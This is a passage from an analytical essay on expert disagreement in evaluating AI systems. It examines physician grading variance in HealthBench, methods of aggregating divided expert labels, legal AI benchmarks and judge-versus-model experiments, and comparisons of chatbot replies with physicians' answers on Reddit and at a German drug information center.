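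Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in labels, and differences between the criteria being graded accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was residual. The first two shares mean that a physician's pass rate typically differed from the average by about 7 percentage points, and a criterion's by about 17.

The low figure for physicians means that disagreement does not come mainly from some physicians grading more strictly than others. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criteria also explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

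Several other plausible explanations also accounted for little or none of the disagreement. None of 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a significant difference in disagreement rates. Physicians grading within their own specialty disagreed about as much as those grading outside it, although this was a weak test because each physician's specialty was inferred from the cases they received. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with more evaluative wording, but wording and length together explained about 1% of the variation. A model given a numerical representation of each case's full text did no better than chance at predicting which cases physicians would disagree on.

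The clearest result concerns uncertainty in the patient's question. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the questions by type of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Share on which graders split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

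The odds of graders splitting (the number of split cases for each unanimous one) were about 0.15 for questions with no uncertainty and 0.39 for questions with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which is 2.55 times as high (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06). For questions with genuine medical uncertainty, the odds were 1.01 times those for questions with no uncertainty (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25). In a second set of tags, graders split on 35.3% of cases where the question lacked sufficient context and 25.8% where it had enough.

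This suggests that evaluators could reduce disagreement by writing fuller questions, though perhaps not by much, since the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation. Some of the difference may also come from the criteria. An AI that receives a vague question should often ask for more details, and experts may find it harder to judge whether the AI asked for the right ones. Criteria about seeking context did have the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%.

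The finding about medical uncertainty is narrower than it sounds, because the physicians were judging whether an AI reply met a criterion, such as acknowledging the mixed evidence, rather than whether the 80-year-old should take a statin. Two doctors who would prescribe differently can easily agree on whether a reply meets that criterion, and the group of criteria about expressing uncertainty had the lowest disagreement rate, 19.2%. If the evaluator had used one doctor's recommendation about the statin as the reference answer, the unsettled evidence could have mattered a great deal.

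### What the unexplained 81.8% can mean

The physicians were unanimous on more than three quarters of cases, so the residual is not the rate at which they disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the residual as a mixture of two kinds of noise, using terms from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*. *Pattern noise* is a particular doctor's reaction to a particular case, and *occasion noise* is the same doctor judging the same case differently on another day.

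That description is incomplete because the model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If all the graders agree that one AI reply meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the two replies still ends up in the residual.

We estimate that roughly a quarter of the residual, or slightly more, is not disagreement between graders. With yes/no labels, the variance within a case is half the chance that two graders disagree, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement of every kind makes up around 60% of it. Subtracting the 15.8% that the criteria explain leaves about 23% of the total variance for differences between AI replies that the graders agreed on.

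The rest of the disagreement is hard to explain from these data. In 94.1% of cases there were exactly two graders, so nearly every split was one against one, and there is no way to tell whose view was unusual. No physician graded the same case twice, so slips and changes of mind look the same as settled differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise (the same physician judging differently at different times) might account for 20% to 40% of the residual, but this is an informed guess based on a different task. In the study they draw on, pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) only 53% of the time.

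Specialty, wording and the handful of other features in the analysis do not predict disagreement well, but factors it did not include might explain the remaining 81.8%. That figure does not mean that medicine is ambiguous in 81.8% of cases, and the finding about medical uncertainty is some evidence against that reading.

### Calculations and comforting words

Experts agree much more closely when a calculation can settle the question. Gull and colleagues had fifteen engineers, three from each of five branches, check 300 AI solutions line by line. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.966 on whether the final answer was correct, 0.880 on whether the solution reached each intermediate quantity, and 0.781 on whether each step was sound. Later, three experts classified the error in each of 137 wrong answers, with a kappa of 0.912.

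These problems leave little room for most of the usual causes of disagreement. The same computer code generates the question and calculates every quantity in the solution, so there is a known value to check against that doesn't depend on taste, though engineers can still make mistakes. Each engineer relabeled seven solutions without seeing their earlier labels, and agreed with themselves at a kappa of 0.828. That is only slightly higher than the engineers' agreement with one another on individual steps, so much of their remaining disagreement may have come from each engineer's own inconsistency. The comparison is rough because the sample was small and the two figures use different versions of kappa.

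Empathy is harder to grade. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three communication experts, who also co-wrote the paper, answered questions about each conversation, 21 different questions in all. The study measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large differences on a rating scale more heavily than small ones. The median kappa was 0.58, but values for individual pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 depending on the question.

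The experts agreed most about behavior they could point to in the text. The median kappa was 0.77 for how much practical advice the helper gave and 0.76 for whether the helper tried to explore the other person's feelings, but only 0.29 for whether the reply communicated an understanding of those feelings. Kumar and colleagues conclude that expert labels "should not be treated as ground truth" for this task, and instead compare the AI's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as an expert, with a median of 0.60, although it was compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which is easier to match than a single expert's.

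One part of the study shows that experts can agree with each other and still miss what they are trying to measure. For some conversations, the people who had shared their problems rated how understood, validated or cared for the reply made them feel. On six such qualities, the experts agreed moderately well with each other (median kappas between 0.55 and 0.65), but their agreement with the recipients was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for untrained online raters. Kumar and colleagues caution that both the recipients and the untrained raters may have inflated their ratings to be nice. Still, it seems odd to call the experts' view correct if the question is how the recipient felt.

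In much of medicine and other professional work, experts agree only part of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, but only 48% for atypia. They also cite field trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa for major depression was 0.28 despite a written list of criteria. Outside medicine, graders in GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time. Judges and lawyers regularly disagree about questions that no experiment could settle.

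### Combining divided opinions

An evaluator with several expert opinions has to combine them into a score, and the method can affect the score more than the AI's answers do. Suppose five doctors answer 100 questions from patients on warfarin. They all agree on 60. On the other 40, three doctors recommend the simplest plan, and two would add a precaution, such as an extra blood test for a patient who takes acetaminophen for more than a few days. Both plans are defensible.

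Three AI systems give the agreed answer to all 60 easy questions. On the other 40, one system recommends the simple plan, one adds the precaution, and one gives advice that all five doctors consider dangerous.

| Advice on the 40 divided questions | Majority vote | Average over the five doctors | Match with any doctor | Consensus and divided questions scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plan | 100% | 84% | 100% | 60 of 60 correct, 40 of 40 defensible |
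| Added precaution | 60% | 76% | 100% | 60 of 60 correct, 40 of 40 defensible |
| Dangerous | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60 of 60 correct, 0 of 40 defensible |

Majority vote gives the cautious system the same score as the dangerous one. When the evaluator reduces five doctors' opinions to one label, the data no longer show that two of them would have approved the precaution.

Majority vote removes slips. If each doctor independently gets 5% of yes/no questions wrong, the majority of five is wrong on only about one question in 900. It works much less well when experts hold different views. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that when the correct answer is highly uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. In our example, a sixth doctor with the same range of views would match the majority on about 60% of the divided questions, compared with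 50% for a coin flip.

A tie-breaking vote can also make disagreement look more settled than it is. Philipp and colleagues assigned two physicians to each of 3,600 questions and called in a tenth physician when the first two did not produce a majority. The extra rating resolved 91.6% of the 2,770 answers that lacked one. But if two physicians have split between "correct" and "incorrect", a third vote always creates a majority unless that physician abstains. The 91.6% therefore measures how often the tenth physician gave a verdict, not how often anyone discovered why the others disagreed.

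In *adjudication*, experts look again at a disputed case. Gull and colleagues required all three experts in a branch to approve every template. If any expert objected, the template was revised where the objection was sound, then reviewed again. All 150 templates had unanimous approval after six rounds. In the fifth round, the experts reviewed two questions that now stated the assumptions their answers depended on. One expert then objected that a problem involved compressing organic compounds at temperatures above those at which they decompose. A majority vote would have passed the problem by two to one. Instead, the temperatures were lowered and all three experts approved it.

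Having experts argue until they agree works well when there is a fact for them to find. If two doctors disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand risk justifies a scan, their eventual agreement may only mean that one of them gave in. Experts may also be unable to explain their own standards fully. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model score business proposals as each of nine experts would. For seven of the nine, the model's predictions were less accurate when it had the expert's professional background and written criteria than when it had the background alone. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may have been partly rationalizations. The model was also fairly small, and a stronger one might have made better use of the criteria.

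*Several reference answers* let the evaluator accept any answer that at least one expert would have given. They helped the automated grader in Yim and colleagues' test on wound questions. In the example, this method treats the simple plan and the precaution equally. But it also accepts every expert's mistakes. If five doctors are each independently wrong on 5% of questions, about 23% of questions will have at least one wrong reference answer.

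*Scoring against the spread of opinion* gives partial credit according to how many experts agree. In the simplest version, Resnick and colleagues' method, the evaluator scores the AI against one expert at a time and averages the results. No system that gives a single answer to each question can score above 84% in the example, so the evaluator should report that ceiling along with the score. The simple plan still scores eight points higher than the precaution, only because one more doctor prefers it. For subjective tasks, Lin, Hirota and colleagues favor asking the AI to describe the range of expert opinion instead. That would suit a patient who wants to know that doctors disagree, but it is less useful to one who needs to know what to do tonight.

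*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that requiring an automated grader to match the spread of human labels is too restrictive, because a judgment can be reasonable even if nobody on the panel made it. Three experts rated 712 chatbot replies as fatal, poor or good, and were unanimous on 364 (51.1%). The grader has to match the experts on those replies, but on the rest its judgment only has to fall within the range of reasonable opinion.

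Lin, Gao and colleagues found that the experts split over tone and length, what the user was feeling, and whether the chatbot should offer advice at all. One expert might find a brief reply cold, while another might think it respected the user's privacy. One reply received all three possible scores, and an evaluator would probably gain little by declaring one of them correct.

The approach has two weaknesses. First, someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, which Lin, Gao and colleagues illustrate with two cases but don't measure. Second, whether a case counts as consensus depends on how many experts the evaluator asks. If one expert in ten holds a minority view, a panel of three will miss it 73% of the time and a panel of ten 35% of the time. HealthBench has only two graders for most cases, so many of its apparent consensus cases would probably show disagreement if more physicians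 graded them.

### When the minority is simply wrong

One objection to respecting minority opinions is that some of them are errors. A doctor who tells a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine is wrong. An AI that repeats this advice gets full credit if the evaluator accepts a match with any doctor, and partial credit if the evaluator averages over the doctors. *VariErr NLI* (2024), which studies how people label the logical relationship between two sentences, points out that researchers have neither a theory nor a practical procedure for reliably separating errors from legitimate variation.

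It is hard to tell from the amount of disagreement alone whether experts hold different views or make random slips. If all the HealthBench physicians held identical views and disagreed only because of random slips, each would have to misgrade about 13% of cases to produce the observed 22.5% rate of splits. That is a high error rate, but not an absurd one for people grading thousands of short criteria. Splits are much more common on vague questions, so slips are unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they could be a large part of it.

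Repeat judgments would help to show how much of the disagreement comes from random slips and how much from settled differences of opinion. The evaluator could ask the same physicians to grade the same cases a few weeks later, without showing them their earlier grades. If all the disagreement came from slips, the physicians would contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, on about 22.5% of cases. If it all came from settled differences of opinion, they would almost never contradict themselves. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and it would show roughly how much disagreement is worth preserving. Borgohain and Mariathas consider collecting repeat judgments the most important next step.

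Limited evidence from other tasks suggests that experts are not very consistent in their own judgments. The engineers agreed with themselves only a little more than with their colleagues. When Lin, Hirota and colleagues asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. Some experts may also have had good reasons to change their minds over three months.

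A doctor can be consistently wrong, though. One with an outdated belief about ibuprofen will give the same bad advice every time, and repeat judgments would make that look like a settled difference of opinion. To catch this, the evaluator needs the doctors' reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, annotators explain each label and later judge whether the explanations support the labels. If annotators reject their own earlier label, it counts as an error, but if they stand by it, the disagreement may be legitimate.

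A medical version could also show each doctor the other's reasoning and the relevant studies. The doctor who approved ibuprofen would probably withdraw the advice after seeing the bleeding figures. The two doctors with the feverish child would find that they had imagined different ages, and the evaluator could add the age to the question. The doctors who disagreed about the statin could cite the same trials and still disagree, and those who disagreed about the scan could explain what they were weighing. The evaluator should keep these last two disagreements. The reviews should be anonymous. Otherwise, a junior doctor might withdraw a good answer because a senior colleague gave a different one.

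Adjudicators should also look beyond the point in dispute. In one case that Lin, Gao and colleagues describe, three experts gave a chatbot's reply different scores, but none rated it fatal. The automated grader detected that the chatbot had diagnosed the user and discouraged them from seeing a doctor, which none of the experts had mentioned.

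## Legal questions, where no fact settles which expert is right

Lawyers often have no equivalent of the bleeding data that show a doctor is wrong to recommend ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin. Two lawyers can read the same statutes and cases, disagree about what a client should do, and never find out who was right, because the client can follow only one plan.

How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose a shop owner wants to leave a five-year lease early and asks a lawyer how much notice the lease requires, whether an email sent last month counts as written notice, and whether to move out now or offer the landlord money first.

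Finding the notice period is *extraction*. A reference answer is firm here, because anyone who doubts it can open the lease.

Deciding whether the email counts is *rule application*. The reference answer is correct only for one jurisdiction and date, since another state may treat email differently and a new statute may later change the answer. Some rules also leave more room for disagreement than others. Two lawyers will rarely disagree about whether notice came 180 days in advance, but they may well disagree about whether it was "reasonable."

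Writing to the landlord is *advocacy*. The landlord's lawyer would write the opposite letter, and both letters could be excellent. Advising the owner whether to move out takes *judgment*, because the advice depends on how much risk the owner can take and on a guess about how a judge would use their discretion. An owner with savings might accept the risk of a lawsuit that would ruin someone else. An evaluator can remove some of the disagreement by stating the jurisdiction and the client's side in the question. A client's tolerance for risk is harder to state precisely, and nobody can state how the judge will rule.

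### Turning a case summary into a checklist

*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on long professional tasks, including summarizing a lawsuit from its court filings. A skilled lawyer can need more than ten hours to summarize a complex case. The benchmark has 100 legal cases, each with a summary by a human expert.

To compare the AI's summary with the expert's, Ruan and colleagues developed a method called CLEAR. Legal experts first wrote a rubric of 26 items that a summary for lawyers should cover, such as the cause of action, its basis in a statute or the constitution, and the remedy sought. For each item, GPT-4o collects everything relevant from the expert's summary, or enters "N/A" if there is nothing. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, does the same with the AI's summary. GPT-4o then compares the two completed checklists item by item.

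The comparison runs in both directions. Suppose prisoners sue a county jail over its medical care, and the expert's summary lists two remedies, an injunction and damages. If the AI lists only damages, everything it wrote is in the reference, so the item counts toward *precision*. But the AI left out the injunction, so the item does not count toward *recall*. If the AI lists an injunction, damages and attorneys' fees, the item counts toward recall but not precision, even if the prisoners really did ask for fees. Precision and recall are the shares of items that pass each test, and the final score combines them:

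F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A summary that passes the precision test on 5 of the 26 items and the recall test on 4 has an F1 of 17%.

The best of the 11 models, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 16.5% on the case summaries. In another legal task, models read transcripts and wrote a statement of facts, the part of a brief that describes what happened. None reached 8%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

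The scores were hard to interpret even at the time. Across the whole benchmark, the models wrote something relevant to more than 67% of checklist items, and Ruan and colleagues warn that such answers can look expert while being wrong. But some of what didn't match the expert's answer may have been correct, since CLEAR treats a real remedy that the expert left out the same way as an invented one. A second lawyer would also lose points for naming a remedy the first left out, and the main results include no lawyer's score for comparison.

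Someone could check the court file to see whether the prisoners asked for fees, but whether the fees belong in the summary is a matter of judgment. For a statement of facts, that judgment also depends on which side the lawyer represents, because opposing lawyers would choose different facts from the same transcripts. Ruan and colleagues attribute the especially low scores on this task to the complexity of legal argument and the length of the documents. Differences over which facts to include may also have contributed.

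The automated steps seem fairly reliable. In checks on case summaries and clinical notes, the extracted checklists were more than 90% faithful and complete. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the case summaries, they agreed with a kappa of 0.81, although two automated graders can make the same mistakes. Ruan and colleagues also tried cheaper graders, whose scores tracked GPT-4o's least closely on the two legal tasks.

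### Judges and language models on the same case

Experiments suggest that judges, the obvious experts on applying legal rules, do not always apply them. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had US federal judges decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and legal policy but never the defendant's character.

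An abstract in Open Legal Blog Archive's *Experimental Judicial Decisionmaking Studies External Validity* (2023) compares the 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. Unlike the judges' decisions, the students' decisions followed the precedent and showed no strong association with sympathy.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post drafted by Claude from the paper and edited by Posner and Saran, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

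Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a more ordinary case, a lawsuit over a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. In the experiment, each judge sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota and had to decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applied. Wyoming has a fairly rigid rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, often the state where both parties live. The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

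They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, adds that the human judges were inconsistent and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

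Comparing the consistency of the 61 judges with that of GPT-5 is a little misleading, because the judges are different people, whereas repeated answers from GPT-5 are more like one judge deciding the same case many times. A single judge might also be very consistent.

### Did the judges make mistakes?

One reading is that the judges erred and the models did not. A war criminal's likability has no bearing on whether a lower court applied the law correctly. The judges may have agreed, since none gave likability as a reason. They may not have noticed its influence, or they may have preferred not to admit it.

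The other reading is that the judges used discretion that the models lack. Posner and Saran argue in their post that experienced judges know when strict adherence to precedent would be unjust. Their argument also relies on GPT-4o's resemblance to the law students, who are not qualified to be judges. Posner asked in the lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also suggested that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what motivates judges.

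Judges are better qualified than students overall, but not necessarily better in every way the two groups differ. GPT-4o's resemblance to students therefore counts against it only if responding to sympathy is part of what makes judges good at their job, which is the point in dispute.

The car accident case doesn't settle the matter either. If judges depart from the law to be fair to sympathetic people, they should have done so here, especially under South Dakota's looser standard, but they showed no sign of it. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023), Spamann and Klerman report that judges who were supposed to apply that standard tended to follow the older, more rigid rule instead, which looks more like habit than discretion. On the other hand, the judges leaned toward plaintiffs, and Klerman and Spamann note in an earlier abstract that many awarded full compensation when the law seemed to require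 a cap on damages. Some may have thought the cap unfair. The experiment split 61 judges among eight versions of the case, seven or eight to each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of sympathy.

*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did, but acknowledges that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. The original version of *Judge AI* concludes that whether the more law-abiding judge is the better one may depend on questions that have "stumped scholars for centuries."

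### How the answer key decides the winner

An evaluator who wants a score still has to choose a reference, and the choice can reverse the result. Consider two hypothetical judges in the war crimes case, a strict one who always follows the precedent and a lenient one who upholds the decision only against the unsympathetic defendant. They agree on two of the four versions, where precedent and sympathy favor the same outcome. If the precedent is the reference, the strict judge scores 100% and the lenient one 50%. If the lenient judge's decisions are the reference, the scores are reversed. The real judges were less extreme, but GPT-4o would still score much higher against the precedent than against their votes.

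Even with the judges as the reference, the result depends on whether the evaluator uses their decisions or their written reasons. GPT-4o would probably do well again if compared with the written reasons, because the judges wrote about the precedent and left out sympathy. Most expert answers that evaluators collect are written explanations like these, so they may show how experts justify decisions better than how they make them.

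Another option is to average many judges' decisions. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) concedes that nobody knows the correct sentence for a crime and uses the judges' average sentence as a benchmark. Every language model tested deviated less from that average than the judges did. The paper concludes that, with the right prompts, models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

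The argument holds for a model that always gives exactly the judges' average sentence, because that average can't be further from the right sentence than the judges typically are, whatever the right sentence is. It doesn't hold for a model that is merely close to the average, so a model that was always a little too lenient could pass the study's test. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years. Their average is 4 years, and they deviate from it by 1.2 years on average. A model that gives 3 years deviates by only 1 year, so it beats the judges by the study's measure. But if the right sentence is 6 years, the model is off by 3 years and the judges by 2 on average.

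There may also be no single right sentence for a crime. Many people think similar crimes should get similar sentences, and a model whose sentences are near the average would help with that, even if the average is debatable. Others care about who decides. For close calls, Posner said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Scoring a system against an answer key can't measure whether it satisfies that preference.

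### Practicing lawyers as a baseline

The *Vals Legal AI Report* of February 2025 compared four commercial AI tools with practicing lawyers on seven common tasks, using more than 500 examples supplied by law firms. The lawyers came from Cognia, a legal services provider, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). They did not know they were part of a study. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) explains that the assignments looked like ordinary client requests. An automated grader compared every response with a reference answer, with no information about who or what had written it.

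The table combines lawyers' scores from Vals AI and the two news reports with the best AI score on each task.

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Extracting data | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Summarizing documents | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Analyzing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Redlining (marking changes to a contract) | 79.7% | 65.0% |
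| Researching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |

The AI tools did best on tasks that mostly involve finding things in documents. The lawyers did better than the tools at redlining, where a good edit depends on which side the client is on, and at multistep research in company filings, which only one tool attempted. The tools tested were early 2025 products, so the lawyers may no longer be ahead.

The lawyers' score of 50.3% on summaries is surprisingly low for people who summarize documents for a living. They thought the assignment was routine, so they may have been careless. But competent lawyers can also choose different points to include, and a grader with one model answer will mark down a lawyer whose choices differ from it. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

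Vendors chose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew from the ones in this report before publication, so the best AI scores may make the industry look better than it is. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2025), by the legal services company Elevate, argues that the report gives too few details of its method, so the results could look better or worse depending on what a reader assumes. It also notes that the report claimed to be only a "vibe check" on the quality of legal AI.

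A second edition of Vals AI's *VLAIR*, from October 2025, covered legal research and addressed some of these problems. Law firms wrote 200 questions about US law, with ideal answers and the sources they expected. A US law firm supplied lawyers experienced in legal research, who received the same instructions as the AI products. They had two weeks to answer and could use any tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what wrote it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the citations for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

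The lawyers scored 69%, and the four AI products, including ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78%. Vals AI also reports that AI beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, their average margin was 9 points. Those margins can't describe the average AI product, because the overall gap would then be about 21 points instead of 5 to 9.

The lawyers scored zero less often than the AI products but received partial credit more often. Vals AI thinks this is because lawyers tend to give short, direct answers, which may have omitted parts of the law firms' reference answers. The shop owner might prefer a short answer to a complete one, and the lawyers may have been writing for a client like that. Graders could depart from a reference answer that was incomplete or slightly wrong. This protected longer answers that went beyond the reference, but it gave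 less protection to short answers that left out something the law firm thought essential.

Scores were 14 points lower on average for the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. One question named the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products noticed and answered under the correct law, but a grader who followed the question literally could have marked those answers wrong. Vals AI dropped the question because the error was unintentional.

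### How far law professors agree

Lawyers who can't agree on an answer might still agree on which of two is better. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 professors of contract law from 14 American law schools. The professors wrote short answers to students' questions, spending about three minutes on each. Then, in 2,918 blinded comparisons, they chose the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time.

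The 40 questions ranged from recalling a case to defending a policy. Some questions about hypothetical cases had a clear answer, such as whether someone can accept an offer by telegram when the offer requires skywriting. Others involved a vague standard, such as whether an aunt makes an enforceable contract by promising her nephew a stipend for quitting his part-time job.

Salinas and colleagues measured how often two professors made the same choice between Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer and a colleague's. Professors agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on questions about a particular case or statute, and 65% on both hypotheticals and questions of doctrine. Agreement was highest on policy questions, even though two opposing answers to a policy question can both be good. Salinas and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared professional standard for what makes a good answer.

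The evidence is strong for policy questions but thin for the others. On hypotheticals, the professors preferred Gemini's answer about 74% of the time. Two professors who each picked it at random at that rate would agree on about 62% of pairs, so the observed 65% is hardly more than chance. Salinas and colleagues compare agreement with the lowest rate that the AI's win rates allow, an easier test to pass. On policy questions, chance agreement would be at most about 65%, well below the observed 77%.

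The professors all taught from the same casebook, and only 16 of the 60 invited took part. Practicing lawyers from different states, representing different clients, might agree less.

The professors could flag any answer as harmful to a student's learning, and they flagged about 12% of their colleagues' answers, compared with 3.5% of the AI's. They flagged one professor's answers 1% of the time and another's almost 40% of the time, so an evaluator who used a single professor's answers as the gold standard could have ended up with either of these two.

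## Expert answers collected from online forums

An answer key can depend on both who the expert was and where they were writing. The doctor who sent the warfarin patient two sentences might have written a full page in a hospital consultation or a single line on Reddit.

Forum answers appeal to researchers because they are public and already written. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues explain that American privacy law kept them from entering patients' messages from a health system into ChatGPT, so they used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions that had about 474,000 members at the time. Anyone can reply, but moderators check the credentials of health professionals, which appear beside their replies. The forum also flags questions that already have an answer. This helps volunteers find patients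 who are still waiting, but it may discourage a second doctor from adding what the first left out. Only 13 of the 195 exchanges in the study had a second reply from a physician.

Volunteers on the forum work for free, cannot examine the patient or see their medical record, and usually have no duty of care, the legal responsibility a doctor takes on when treating someone. Short answers make sense under these conditions. "No, take acetaminophen" deals with the main danger to the warfarin patient, who can always write back. A doctor might also reply with a question, such as whether the patient has kidney disease. Many good consultations start that way, but a question makes a poor reference answer because it contains nothing that an AI system's answer to the patient could match.

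### GPT-3.5 against Reddit's volunteers

In December 2022, Ayers and colleagues entered the 195 questions into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals compared each pair of replies without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

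GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the result is now only of historical interest, but evaluators can still learn from the study's design. The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. A quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer. One patient had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote that the patient would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye after any chemical splash, and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes and which symptoms needed immediate attention. All three graders preferred ChatGPT's reply.

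Graders sometimes preferred the reply they rated lower for quality. Another patient had run into a metal bar and had a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and said to go to the emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. The three graders gave this reply 4.67 out of 5 for quality and ChatGPT's 4.33, but all of them preferred ChatGPT's, which they found much more empathetic.

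ChatGPT's win rate fell to 71.4% against physician replies of above-median length and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. Combined with the overall figure, these rates imply a win rate of about 86% against the shorter half and 81% against the quarter just above the median, so most of the drop came with the longest replies. Even the longest quarter started at only about 62 words, and the published figures imply that it averaged at most 175 words, fewer than ChatGPT's overall average.

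The size of ChatGPT's lead depended on how much the physician had written, for several possible reasons. Longer replies may contain more useful advice, or graders may simply like length. The physicians who wrote more may also have been more careful, or had questions that were easier to answer well. Reply length was not randomly assigned, so the data cannot separate these explanations. They also cannot show who would have won at equal length, because few physicians wrote as much as ChatGPT.

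The graders were health professionals who also co-authored the study. They preferred ChatGPT's replies but did not check the replies for accuracy or fabricated information, so the study does not show that ChatGPT's medical advice was more often correct.

### The same model against a hospital's drug specialists

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of a drug information center at Hannover Medical School in Germany. Physicians and pharmacists at the center draft answers to questions from health professionals, and a senior physician discusses and approves each one. The study used 70 consecutive queries from 2023 and a five-point quality scale modeled on the Reddit study's.

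This time the three graders, who had one, four and 23 years of experience, preferred the answers from the center's physicians to ChatGPT's 98.6%, 97.1% and 100% of the time. Each gave the center's answers a median quality score of 5 and ChatGPT's a median of 2. The graders reported factual errors in 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's answers and 6% to 17% of the center's. For example, ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The center's most serious errors were omissions, such as not mentioning that taking aspirin with the blood thinner tinzaparin increases the risk of bleeding.

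The center's answers were short too, with a median of 77 words against ChatGPT's 186, so a brief answer can beat a longer one if it is good enough. Krichevsky and colleagues estimate from experience that the experts still typically needed 30 to 120 minutes to write each one.

The senior physician's checks may not fully explain the reversal, because the questions were different as well. Nearly all the Hannover queries came from physicians and concerned particular patients, and more than half involved drug interactions. ChatGPT also received them in German, with unexplained medical abbreviations. It may have done badly on these questions no matter who wrote the human answers.

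The quality ratings suggest that both the questions and the venue mattered. ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.13 on Reddit questions but had a median of 2 in Hannover, perhaps because the Hannover questions were harder for it. Physicians' answers averaged 3.26 on Reddit and had a median of 5 in Hannover, even though the Hannover questions were probably harder for physicians too. The center's experts and procedures may have produced better answers. This comparison is rough because the two studies had different graders, and a grader who sees two answers side by side may rate one lower because the other is so good.

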